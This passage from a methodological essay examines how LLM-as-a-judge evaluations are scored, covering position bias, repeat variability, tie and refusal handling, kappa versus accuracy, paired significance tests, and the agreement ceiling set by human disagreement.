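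They also found that position matters most when the texts are close in quality. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict after a swap on 96% of the pairs that teachers had rated furthest apart, and on 66% of the closest pairs. They argue that a flip on a close pair is effectively a tie, which seems right for this model. It doesn't explain the flips by Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, which kept its verdict on only 46% of the furthest pairs.

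### What a flipped verdict is worth

After running both orders, researchers have to decide how to score flips, the pairs on which the judge changes its choice. For example, a judge might be right in both orders on 60 of 100 pairs, wrong in both on 10, and flip on 30. Averaging the two orders gives it half credit for each flip, because it is right in one order and wrong in the other, so its accuracy is 75%. If it has to be right in both orders, its accuracy is 60%. If researchers treat flips as ties and leave them out, as Zheng and colleagues did for their best-known figures, it is right on 60 of the remaining 70 pairs, or 86%.

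On a benchmark with balanced labels, such as SciArena-Eval, this judge would still score about 75% if it saw each pair only once, because a choice that depends only on the answers' position is right about half the time.

The rule can also change which judge looks better. On creative writing, Chen and colleagues averaged the two orders and obtained 58.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 55.9% for Kimi-K2.6. If ties and failed verdicts were rare, subtracting half of each judge's flip rate from these averages gives the share of pairs it got right in both orders, which is about 27% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 51% for Kimi-K2.6. Many of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's correct verdicts depended on the order, so the stricter figure is a useful warning for anyone who plans to show each pair to the judge only once.

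Averaging works better when the judge expresses degrees of preference. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) studies the judge in Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares each model with a fixed baseline model. It codes verdicts from −2 (strongly for the baseline) to 2 (strongly for the other model). If the judge gives 2 in one order and −1 in the other, the average is 0.5 and the baseline loses, whereas Zheng and colleagues' rule would record a tie.

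### Asking the same judge again

Even with the order of the answers fixed, a prompted judge can give different verdicts on the same pair. A language model chooses its words partly at random, and a small difference early in an explanation can lead to a different conclusion. A parameter called temperature sets the degree of randomness.

Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judge 29 pairs of answers 50 times each, at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority verdict for that pair. The rate averaged 2.9% on 14 of the pairs and 23.6% on the other 15. Yagubyan then drew smaller samples from the 50 verdicts to see how many repeats a majority vote needs to reliably match the majority of all 50.

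| Pairs | Repeats for a 90% match | Repeats for a 95% match |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 3 | 11 |
| The 14 steadier pairs | 1 | 3 |
| The 15 less steady pairs | 15 | more than 50 |

A single verdict matched the full majority 86.6% of the time. The paper's abstract suggests that 15 repeats are enough for the less steady pairs, but the detailed results show that 15 reach only the 90% level. Everyday use probably requires fewer repeats, because Yagubyan chose answers of nearly equal quality. The order of the answers also varied at random between repeats, so some of the changes in verdict may come from position bias.

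Setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose the most probable word, reduced the rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. In a larger test, *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero and measured how often two runs disagreed. The disagreement rate ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, depending partly on the benchmark. Ayyagari suspects the cause is tiny rounding differences in how servers process requests in batches, but did not test this.

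The two papers' rates aren't directly comparable. If nine of ten runs choose A and one chooses B, Yagubyan's measure is 10%, while Ayyagari's is 20% because 9 of the 45 possible pairs of runs disagree.

Repeating a question only reduces random variation in the judge's verdicts. If the judge misinterprets the task or always favours the second answer, it will do so in every run. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts were almost perfectly repeatable in Ayyagari's test, but it was also the judge that strongly favoured the second summary in *BayesJudge*. Repetition doesn't remove the effect of the prompt's wording either. When Yagubyan reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases.

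Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, tested how far judges that give repeatable scores can still disagree with people. A small version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, wrote three answers to each of 100 questions on facts, instructions, mathematics, reasoning and writing. Nine people scored all 300 answers from 0 to 100. Two judges small enough to run on a local computer, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, then scored each answer three times on the same scale.

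| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given the same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average overscoring | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the judge's scores rose and fell exactly in line with the human scores, and 0 would mean that there was no linear relation. LLaMA-3-8B was more repeatable than the other judge but less accurate, and its correlation with the human scores on mathematics was only 0.026. Disagreement among the human raters can't explain this, since their scores correlated with one another at 0.967 on average. The study covers only two small judges and very weak answers, so stronger judges may do much better, but it still shows that repeatability is poor evidence of accuracy.

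### Reading the whole distribution

Before a language model writes a score, it calculates a probability for each possible next token. Some providers let users see these probabilities, which is a faster way to find out how undecided a judge is than sampling it repeatedly. Suppose a judge gives answer A an 8 with 70% probability and a 9 with 30%, and answer B an 8 with 60% and a 7 with 40%. The most probable score is 8 for both, so a user who reads only the text sees a tie, but the average scores favor A, with 8.3 against 7.6 for B.

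Wang and colleagues compared the two methods with four judges on RewardBench and MT-Bench. The average was more accurate than the most probable verdict in 92 of 120 comparisons. When judges scored answers separately without written reasoning, using the average raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the gain seems to come from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most probable scores were equal on 17% of the pairs, and the averages picked the right answer on 72% of those.

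A judge's scores vary less when it is asked to explain itself first, so averaging them makes less difference. The model has already settled on one line of argument by the time it gives a score. On RewardBench, writing an explanation first reduced the spread of GPT-4o's scores from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale of 0 to 1.

The same approach can reduce the effect of position bias. If the judge gives A a 90% chance in one order and a 40% chance in the other, counting the two verdicts separately gives each answer one vote. Averaging the probabilities gives A a 65% chance.

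### The grading scale

A judge that gives scores also needs a scale. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models score the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10, and from 0 to 100, with fractions allowed. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which reaches 1 only if two sets of scores are identical. Unlike ordinary correlation, it falls if one rater is consistently more generous.

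Agreement between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. The paper recommends 0–5 as the best scale overall, though its lead over 0–100 is small. The best scale also differed between the six benchmarks the items came from. On MT-Bench questions, agreement was highest on 0–10, at 0.570, compared with 0.517 on 0–5 and 0.470 on 0–100. Each benchmark supplied only 25 items, so these rankings could easily change with a larger sample.

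Li and colleagues also checked whether each model's scores agreed across scales, after converting them to the same range. The average agreement was 0.949 on whether a statement is toxic and 0.740 on the open-ended answers of MT-Bench, where Mistral-7B, the weakest judge, had an agreement of 0.479. Some of the disagreement is probably chance, because the models ran at a temperature of 1. But a score of 4 out of 5 and a score of 8 out of 10 on an open-ended answer are clearly not interchangeable.

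A finer scale doesn't necessarily reduce ties. When Wang and colleagues replaced a 9-point scale with a 99-point one, the share of pairs in which both answers had the same most probable score fell from 35% to 24% for Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 17% to 20% for GPT-4o.

### Refusals, overlong inputs and unreadable replies

A short program usually searches a judge's reply for a label such as "A" or "B", but some replies contain no usable verdict, and researchers have to decide what the program will accept. Mikhailov and colleagues reject a reply that contains conflicting decisions, while *Behind Aggregate Scores* uses the last label in the text, so the same reply could count as a failure in one study and a valid verdict in the other. Mikhailov and colleagues also report separately how often a judge follows the requested layout and how often it gives a valid verdict, so that untidy formatting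 doesn't count as poor judgment.

Technical settings can cause many failures. In a pilot, Ayyagari lost about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts because the replies reached the length limit before the verdict appeared. Ayyagari had allowed the model unusually little room for reasoning, which may have caused the problem. Requiring a fixed reply format with a separate field for the verdict almost eliminated these losses.

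Long answers can make the prompt exceed the judge's context window, especially when a rubric and a reference are added. Judges also refuse to score some items. In LongJudgeBench, most refusals concerned questions about criminal law. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a Brazilian Portuguese model, found that Claude as judge refused to score two of the six safety questions, whatever the answer said. The safety average was therefore based on four questions, but the original results didn't show this.

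When a judge fails to give a verdict, researchers can count the item as an error, leave it out, or give it half credit, as though the judge had guessed. This choice can change which judge ranks higher. Suppose judge X answers all 100 items and gets 66 right, while judge Y refuses 10 and gets 63 of the other 90 right. X scores 66% under every rule, but Y scores 63% if refusals count as errors, 70% if they are left out, and 68% if they get half credit.

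| Treatment of failures | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as errors | 66% | 63% |
| Left out | 66% | 70% |
| Half credit | 66% | 68% |

X wins under the first rule and Y under the other two. Chen and colleagues count failures as errors, which suits a developer who needs a verdict on every answer but also penalizes a judge for problems unrelated to its judgment. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses the same rule for its main results, but advises reading the score of one model, Qwen3.6, alongside its accuracy on valid replies alone, because limits on the number of requests kept it from returning some verdicts.

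Leaving out failures can inflate the score of a judge that refuses the hardest items. It can also discard good data. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, one unreadable reply removes both orders of a question from any comparison that involves the affected setup. *JudgeSense* (2026), which tests whether judges keep their verdicts when the prompt is reworded, compares judges only on items that all of them answered. It also reports a second figure that counts every refusal as an inconsistency. It rejects treating a refusal as a third kind of verdict, because a judge that refused every item would then look perfectly consistent.

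## How agreement is counted

Most judge benchmarks report accuracy, the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches the recorded vote. On SciArena-Eval, o3 matched about 1,302 of 2,000 votes, an accuracy of 65.1%. Accuracy doesn't show how well a judge could score without reading the answers. For example, if 90% of a benchmark's labels are A, a judge that always answers "A" scores 90%.

### Agreement beyond chance

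Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, or accuracy, and $p_e$ is the agreement we would expect by chance if the judge gave each verdict as often as it does now, but without regard to the answers. To calculate $p_e$, we multiply the share of items on which the judge gives a verdict by the share of labels with that verdict, then add the results for all possible verdicts. For the judge that always answers "A", $p_e$ is 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9. Its observed agreement is also 0.9, so its kappa is 0.

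When half the labels are A and half are B, chance agreement is 50% however often the judge answers "A". If it answers "A" on a share $q$ of the items, chance agreement is $0.5q + 0.5(1-q) = 0.5$. Kappa is then twice the accuracy minus 1, so o3's accuracy of 65.1% becomes a kappa of about 0.30. Llama 4 Maverick, the weakest judge that Zhao and colleagues tested, had an accuracy of 57.5%, or a kappa of 0.15. On a balanced benchmark like this one, kappa ranks judges in the same order as accuracy and only makes it easier to see that o3 got less than a third of the way from guessing to perfect agreement.

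### When one label is more common

Kappa depends on the mix of labels, so a good judge can have a kappa near 0 when the mix is very uneven. RewardBench's own script for prompted judges shuffles the order of the answers, but Norman and colleagues point out that the standard program for loading the benchmark's items puts every right answer in position A. A judge that is right 95% of the time therefore answers "A" 95% of the time, so its chance agreement is also 95% and its kappa is 0. A judge that is right 60% of the time also has a kappa of 0. When Norman and colleagues shuffled the positions, the kappas of their 21 judges ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

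A low kappa doesn't always mean that one label dominates. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, cites a study with 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59 to show how far kappa can fall when one rating is much more common than the others. But 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.60 even when there are two equally common ratings.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give an example in which two judges look for safety violations in 1,000 answers, 83 of which contain one. Accuracy and kappa are both higher for the judge the researchers consider worse. The kappas in the table are calculated from the published counts.

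| | Stricter judge | More lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught, out of 83 | 63 | 47 |
| False alarms, out of 917 | 133 | 69 |
| Accuracy | 84.7% | 89.5% |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Balanced accuracy | 81% | 75% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of violations that the judge catches and the share of harmless answers that it lets through. A judge that never flagged an answer would have an accuracy of 91.7%, higher than that of either of these judges, but a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

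Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy for comparing how often different models misbehave. The difference a judge measures between two models is, on average, the true difference multiplied by the amount by which the judge's catch rate exceeds its false-alarm rate. If one model breaks the rules 10 percentage points more often than another, the stricter judge will measure an average difference of 6.1 points and the more lenient one 4.9. False alarms might matter more for other purposes, such as blocking answers automatically.

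They consider plain accuracy suitable for pairwise comparisons because the labels are balanced. But pairwise labels aren't automatically balanced. The labels in SciArena-Eval are balanced only because the researchers balanced the votes, and the preferences in PRIMEAPE are unbalanced.

### Sampling error

A benchmark contains only some of the questions that people might ask, and a different set would give a slightly different score. For an accuracy $p$ on $n$ items, the usual 95% interval is

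$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

o3's accuracy is 65.1%, plus or minus 2.1 points (63.0% to 67.2%). OpenAI's smaller o4-mini scored 64.8%, a difference of about six items in 2,000, so these totals don't show which of the two is the better judge. The margin is wider for a single discipline, and would be 4.2 points for 500 items at the same accuracy.

Norman and colleagues give no intervals for their agreement figures, on the grounds that they ran each judge on the whole benchmark rather than a sample. That would be reasonable if only those items mattered, but someone choosing a judge wants to know how it will do on new answers.

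The formula also assumes that the items are independent. The 500 healthcare items in SciArena-Eval come from at most 16 voters, so they provide less information than items from 500 different people would. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluation results, notes that the error can be more than three times as large once researchers account for repeated sampling of the same item. Repeated voters cause the same kind of problem as repeated items, so the margin of 2.1 points is probably too small.

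### Two judges on the same items

Comparing two judges' separate confidence intervals ignores that both judged the same items. Some votes are hard for any judge to predict, and a benchmark with many of them lowers both scores. A paired test removes the effect of this shared difficulty by using only the items that one judge got right and the other got wrong.

McNemar's test, which *LLMAdBench* uses to compare its judges, works this way. If $n_{10}$ is the number of items that only the first judge got right, and $n_{01}$ the number that only the second got right, the test calculates

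$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|n_{01} - n_{10}| - 1)^2}{n_{01} + n_{10}}$$

Suppose one judge is right on 1,300 of 2,000 items and another is right on 1,240 of the same items. The result of McNemar's test for a difference between them depends on how much their errors overlap. If the judges were equally good, the test statistic would exceed 3.84 less than 5% of the time.

| Items that only one judge got right | Right only for the first | Right only for the second | $\chi^2$ |
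|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 180 | 120 | 11.6 |
| 1,000 | 530 | 470 | 3.5 |

The accuracies are 65% and 62% in both cases, but only the first case gives good evidence that one judge is better. The six-item difference between o3 and o4-mini would pass the test only if the two models were right and wrong on the same items except for those six, which is very unlikely for two judges that are each wrong about 700 times.

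Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, calculates how many items a benchmark needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two models. Distinguishing a model that scores 65% from one that scores 60% takes 1,028 items if the correlation between their right and wrong answers is 0.30. With the same correlation, the formula gives about 280,000 items for distinguishing 65.1% from 64.8%. SciArena-Eval's 2,000 items are enough to detect a difference of about 3.5 percentage points.

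Across 40 comparisons of models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that the paired test typically needed less than half as many items as a standard formula for unpaired samples calls for. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) estimates that averaging over repeated runs can also lower the standard error of a paired comparison on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, from about 4 points to between 1 and 2.

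A reader can't run a paired test on published totals, so *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises researchers to report the differences between models, the standard errors of those differences, and the correlations between the models' scores. If a study compares many judges, some differences will look significant by chance. *LLMAdBench* adjusts for this with the Holm procedure, which sets a stricter threshold as the number of comparisons grows.

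### Three ways to count a tie

Researchers can drop ties, count them as a third answer, or give half credit when one side calls a tie and the other picks a winner. Suppose a judge and a person compare 100 pairs of answers. They choose the same winner on 50 and opposite winners on 10. Both call a tie on 10, and on the other 30 only one of them does. If the person called 20 ties in all, the three rules give these results:

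| Rule | This judge | A judge that guesses among A, B and tie | A judge that always says "tie" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop pairs with a tie from either side | 83% | 50% | no pairs left |
| Count a tie as a third answer | 60% | 33% | 20% |
| Give half credit | 75% | 53% | 60% |

Dropping ties tests whether the judge picks the right winner when there is one, but the result depends on whose ties are dropped. For their 85% figure, Zheng and colleagues left out every pair that either people or the judge called a tie, which lets a judge improve its score by calling a tie whenever a pair is hard. Norman and colleagues left out only the pairs that people had called ties, so a judge couldn't avoid the remaining pairs by calling them ties.

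Counting a tie as a third verdict tests whether a judge recognizes a close pair, but when people prefer one answer, a tie scores no better than picking the wrong winner. Half credit for a tie fixes this, but it also rewards a judge that always calls a tie.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) counts ties as a third answer on 400 MT-Bench pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best result, with 71.0% agreement and a kappa of 0.549. The comparable figure for GPT-4 in 2023 is 66%, since its 85% on the same benchmark excludes ties. Soumik concludes that the cheaper Gemini model can outperform leading models, because Claude Sonnet 4 reached 69.5% with the same prompting method. But the difference is only six items, and each score has a margin of error of about 5 points. The results support using the Gemini model because it costs about one-fifteenth as much, but they don't show that it is a better judge.

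The choice of rule can change human agreement even more. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had pairs of experts compare long research reports for a benchmark called ScholarQA-CS2. The experts agreed on 55.0% of the comparisons when it counted as a disagreement for one expert to call a tie and the other to choose a report. Hwang and colleagues say agreement rises to 82.9% if those cases get half credit, and that their stricter rule partly explains why their agreement figures are lower than those of similar studies.

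The 82.9% can't be half credit in the usual sense. If the experts agreed fully on 55.0% of pairs, half credit on all the others would bring the total to only 77.5%. The researchers could have reached 82.9% by giving full credit whenever just one expert called a tie, if this happened on about 28% of pairs. They could also have reached it by dropping such pairs, if these made up about 34% of the total. Half credit would give 69% in the first case and 72% in the second. In either case, the experts chose opposite winners on fewer than one pair in five, and most of their disagreements were about whether there was a winner.

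Judges that give scores on a fine scale rarely produce exact ties, so Hwang and colleagues had to decide how close two scores must be to count as a tie. They chose the threshold that made the judge's share of ties as close as possible to the experts' share. This prevents the judge from losing points simply because it calls fewer ties than people do. Because they set the threshold on the same data they used to measure agreement, the measured agreement may be slightly too high.

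### How far correction for chance lowers the scores

Norman and colleagues ran 21 judges from nine providers on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench in March and April 2026, collecting about 541,000 judgments in 118 runs. They argue that accuracy greatly overstates how well judges can tell answers apart, and they call the difference between accuracy and kappa "kappa deflation". The table shows averages over the 21 judges.

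| Benchmark | Accuracy | Kappa | Difference in points | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 83.1% | 0.44 | 38.6 | 16.9% |
| JudgeBench | 79.1% | 0.55 | 23.7 | 20.9% |
| RewardBench | 91.2% | 0.81 | 10.2 | 8.8% |

The differences between accuracy and kappa are less alarming than they look. With two balanced outcomes, kappa is twice the accuracy minus 1, so the difference equals the error rate. This nearly holds on JudgeBench and RewardBench. Correcting for chance therefore adds little to what accuracy already shows about these judges.

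On MT-Bench, the 38.6-point gap between accuracy and kappa is more than twice the error rate. Norman and colleagues attribute this to chance agreement, which is about one third for three balanced outcomes. But at that level of chance, 83% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.75, and a kappa of 0.44 would require only 63% agreement. Their accuracy probably leaves out the pairs people called ties, while their kappa includes them. If so, about 20 points of the gap come from the change in how ties are treated and 18 or 19 from the correction for chance.

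The average of 63% is close to what Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties included, so the low kappa on MT-Bench seems real. The low kappa means judges are poor at predicting when people will call a tie, which the usual figure of about 85% doesn't show.

The study also found that a judge's rank depends heavily on the benchmark. Ranked by kappa, Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 came 17th on MT-Bench and fifth on JudgeBench. Some of this difference is sampling error, because only 0.03 separates fifth place from 15th on MT-Bench, and each kappa has a margin of error of about that size. JudgeBench has far fewer items, but its kappas range from 0.27 to 0.88, so Llama's low rank there is more informative than its high rank on MT-Bench.

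Norman and colleagues recommend making kappa the main figure, testing each judge on at least two kinds of benchmark, and checking for position bias separately. The separate check matters because neither accuracy nor kappa shows why a judge is wrong. Qwen 3 8B gave nearly identical verdicts when asked again, but on JudgeBench it changed its choice on 37% of pairs when the answers swapped places.

### Judges within the human range

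A kappa of 0.6 might be excellent on a task where people rarely agree and poor on one where they nearly always do. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests whether a judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another. The researchers, at Nvidia, had three annotators and 54 models compare 1,994 answers to factual questions with reference answers and score each 0, 0.5 or 1. This tests correctness, which people agree on more easily than they agree on which of two essays they prefer.

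Han and colleagues first discarded any judge whose scores had a correlation below 0.80 with the average human score, which left 36. Correlation alone is not enough, because a judge that always scored 0.3 too low would still correlate perfectly with people. They then calculated each judge's average kappa with the three annotators and expressed it as a distance from the human average:

$$z = \frac{\kappa_{\text{judge}} - \mu_{\text{human}}}{\sigma_{\text{human}}}$$

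Here $\mu_{\text{human}}$ is the average kappa between pairs of annotators and $\sigma_{\text{human}}$ is the standard deviation of those kappas. By this measure, 23 judges fell within one standard deviation of the human average, which the researchers call "human-like". Another four scored above that range.

The count of 23 human-like judges is uncertain because three annotators form only three pairs, which is very little data for estimating a spread. The count also depends on the limit, dropping to 12 at half a standard deviation and rising to 29 at one and a half. The published values also don't fit the formula. The average kappa between annotators was 0.801, yet one Qwen model with a kappa of 0.780 has a $z$ of almost exactly 0. Han and colleagues say that the human average changes with the judge in the group, but their formula uses only the human pairs. Comparing kappas directly is simpler,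 and five of the 54 judges scored above the human average of 0.801.

A higher kappa than the human average doesn't necessarily mean better judgment. Han and colleagues suggest that the four judges above the human range may be more reliable than a single annotator, or may miss subtleties that lead people to disagree. The same uncertainty applies to judges below the range, which include GPT-5-chat, while the much older Llama 3 70B is above the range. GPT-5-chat may be a worse judge, or it may notice errors that the annotators overlooked.

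### Reading a published accuracy

Before comparing two published accuracies, a reader should check how many outcomes the judge could choose from, how ties were handled, and how balanced the labels were, because together these determine the score expected by chance. The reader should also look for an uncertainty interval and a human score calculated by the same rules. The table lists these details for three results from this and earlier sections.

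| | o3 on SciArena-Eval | GPT-4 on MT-Bench, first question | Gemini 2.5 Flash on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.1% | 85% | 71.0% |
| Outcomes counted | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Ties | dropped | dropped | third answer |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 50% | about 36% |
| Approximate 95% margin | 2.1 points | 2.4 points | 5 points |
| Human agreement | 82% | 81% | 63% to 67% |

SciArena's figure for human experts, 82% agreement on 400 pairs, seems to include ties, unlike o3's. Zhao and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.76 alongside it. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, such as a tie against a win, but with only two outcomes there are no near misses, and 82% agreement would mean a kappa of about 0.64. Ties and "both bad" votes made up only 7% of the votes in the first release, so the mismatch probably changes the comparison by a few points at most. The gap between o3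 and the experts is 17 points, far more than sampling error or the treatment of ties would be likely to produce.

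## The highest score that human disagreement allows

No judge could match every vote on SciArena-Eval, so an accuracy of 65.1% should be compared with a limit below 100%. Suppose 70 of 100 researchers would prefer answer A to answer B, and the benchmark has recorded the vote of one of them. A judge that sees only the question and the answers can't determine whether that voter was among the 70 or the 30. Its best choice is A, which has a 70% chance of matching the vote. The agreement ceiling is the average of these limits over all the items, and it is the highest accuracy any judge could reach.

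Researchers often treat the rate at which two people agree as the highest score a judge can reach. When a judge is scored against single votes, the real maximum is usually higher than this rate, but the rate still narrows it to a range.

### From human agreement to a ceiling

Suppose that voters choose between two answers, with no ties, and that a share $m$ of them prefer the more popular one. Two voters chosen at random agree if both pick the popular answer or both pick the other:

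$$P(\text{two people agree}) = m^2 + (1-m)^2$$

The best possible judge always picks the more popular answer, so it matches a single vote with probability $m$, the majority's share of the votes. On a pair of answers that splits voters 70 to 30, this judge matches 70% of the votes, while two voters agree with each other 58% of the time.

A benchmark mixes pairs with different splits. Let $d = 2m - 1$ be the popular answer's lead, which is 0 when voters split evenly and 1 when they are unanimous. Two people then agree with probability $(1+d^2)/2$, and the best judge matches a vote with probability $(1+d)/2$. With bars for averages over all items, human agreement $a$ and the ceiling $c$ are

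$$a = \frac{1+\overline{d^2}}{2}, \qquad c = \frac{1+\overline{d}}{2}$$

Because $d$ lies between 0 and 1, $d^2$ is never larger than $d$, so the ceiling is at least as high as human agreement. The average of $d$ also can't exceed the square root of the average of $d^2$, which is $\sqrt{2a-1}$. Together these give the range

$$a \;\le\; c \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

Where the ceiling falls in this range depends on how the disagreement is spread across the items. The table shows the two extremes when humans agree 82% of the time.

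| | Some pairs unanimous, the rest coin flips | All pairs equally contested |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | 64% of pairs unanimous, 36% split 50–50 | every pair split 90–10 |
| Two people agree | 64% + 18% = 82% | 81% + 1% = 82% |
| Best judge matches a vote | 64% + 18% = 82% | 90% |

### SciArena and MT-Bench measured against their ceilings

SciArena's experts agreed on 82% of the 400 pairs that a second expert judged, so the ceiling for a judge's score is between 82% and 90%. Guessing gives 50%, so a judge can gain at most 32 to 40 points over guessing. o3 gained 15.1, or roughly 38% to 47% of the possible gain. Disagreement among voters therefore explains only part of its low score. The 82% has a margin of error of about 4 points, which widens the ceiling's range to roughly 78% to 92%.

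On MT-Bench, people agree with each other 81% of the time, which puts the highest score a judge can get between 81% and 89%. GPT-4's 85% is within that range, so it could have reached that score by siding with the majority, without surpassing people. Norman and colleagues tested 21 newer judges, and none beat 85%. If the highest possible score is near the middle of the range, none of them could have done much better.

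A smaller study, *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026), shows the same pattern. In it, a language model played students with different tastes and chose between tutors' answers. To check the model's choices, two of the researchers each predicted what the described student would prefer in the same 204 comparisons. They agreed with each other 69.6% of the time, while the model agreed with them 74.0% and 73.0% of the time. By the formula, the ceiling lies between 70% and 81%, so the model had room to improve. Its average lead of 3.9 points over human agreement could also be chance, since the 95% interval runs from −2.5 to 10.0.

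### Labels based on several votes

Asking more people about each pair and using the majority choice as the label can raise the highest possible score. If each person independently picks the popular answer with probability $m$, a majority of three picks it with probability $m^3 + 3m^2(1-m)$. The best judge always picks the popular answer, so it matches the label with the same probability.

| Share preferring the popular answer | Label is one vote | Majority of three | Majority of five |
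|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 68% |
| 75% | 75% | 84% | 90% |
| 90% | 90% | 97% | 99% |

Extra votes don't help on evenly split pairs, because a large panel's majority is still a coin flip. If all of SciArena's disagreement came from such pairs, collecting three votes per item would leave the ceiling at 82%. If every pair were split 90–10, three votes would raise the ceiling from 90% to about 97%.

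The same judge can therefore look much better against a panel than against its members. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and an automated judge scored 168 images. The judge's kappa was between 0.53 and 0.58 with each person and 0.73 with the majority of the four. The paper notes that 0.73 is higher than the kappa between any two of the people, but this compares agreement with a group to agreement with an individual. The judge's lead is smaller in a fairer comparison the paper also reports, where its scores had a correlation of 0.70 with the average of the four people, and each person's scores had a correlation of 0.59 to 0.66 with the average of the other three.

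*Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) takes its experts' average kappa with one another, 0.724, as the highest score a judge could get. It reports that GPT-5.5 reached 82% of this ceiling, based on a kappa of 0.591 with the experts' majority vote. This mixes the two kinds of comparison. When two verdicts are equally common, a kappa of $k$ between humans allows the best judge a kappa of up to $\sqrt{k}$ with a single human's vote, and possibly more with a majority vote. Here $\sqrt{k}$ is 0.85, and GPT-5.5's kappa is 69% of that.

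An earlier study, *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024), estimated ceilings by drawing one person's answers at random 1,000 times and averaging their agreement with the pooled answers. It warns that models may exceed these estimates because the estimates contain errors. Models could exceed even error-free estimates, because the method measures how well a typical person matches the group, and a model can match the group more closely than that.

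### Ceilings estimated from too few votes

With many votes on every pair, researchers could measure each split directly and calculate the ceiling instead of a range. With only a few votes, the same calculation gives a ceiling that is too high. If researchers treated each of SciArena's 400 pairs as unanimous when its two votes matched and evenly split when they differed, they would estimate a ceiling of 82% plus half of 18%, or 91%, which is above the top of the possible range. The estimate is too high because a pair that splits voters 70–30 gets two matching votes 58% of the time and is then counted as unanimous. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) addresses this bias for emotion labels and notes that earlier work on disagreement had not.

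The bias is still large with five votes. *TASTE* (2026), a collection of designers' preferences between AI-generated graphic designs, is unusual in publishing its own ceilings. On average, 74.1% of a five-person panel sided with the panel's majority. But at least three of five people must be on the same side, so five people flipping coins would average 69%. *TASTE* also calculates a ceiling of 76.7% by giving a judge full credit on pairs with a clear majority and half credit on closely split ones. It advises readers to suspect leaked test data or faulty labels if a model scores above 78%. The warning is sensible, but the exact threshold is uncertain because a closely split panel may still reflect a real preference that a good judge could predict.

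Splitting a panel in two and comparing the halves gives a better check of agreement. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) did this with recordings of synthetic speech. On recordings from commercial systems, 76% of listeners sided with the majority, counting only pairs with a clear majority. But when the researchers randomly divided the 15 listeners for each pair into two groups, the groups' majorities agreed only 53% of the time. Chance would give 50%, so most of the apparent consensus depended on which listeners happened to be on the panel. On an older collection with more obvious audio faults, the two groups agreed 81% of the time.

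### Where the derivation can fail

The derivation requires that the people who supplied the labels and the people used to measure agreement vote independently and come from the same population. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, tested a closely related assumption on 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists had checked each X-ray for nine conditions, and three others did the same separately. If the other three vote in the same proportions as the first five, they should match the majority label 60% of the time when the five had split three to two. They did so 63% of the time, and 95% of the time when the five had been nearly or completely unanimous. The assumption held well for people with the same training doing the same task.

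The upper end of the range is less certain on SciArena, where the second expert didn't write the question and may disagree simply from having misread it. In an extreme case, everyone who might have asked a question would vote the same way, but outside experts would guess that vote correctly only 82% of the time. A perfect judge could then reach 100%. The lower end still holds, because a judge that picks the answer askers usually prefer will match their votes at least as often as outside experts do. Choosing a second expert from the first one's field may have had the opposite effect, making the two agree more often than two randomly chosen researchers would.

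The 400 pairs probably also included some ties, while SciArena-Eval has none. Without the tied pairs, human agreement, and therefore the ceiling on a judge's score, might be a few points higher.

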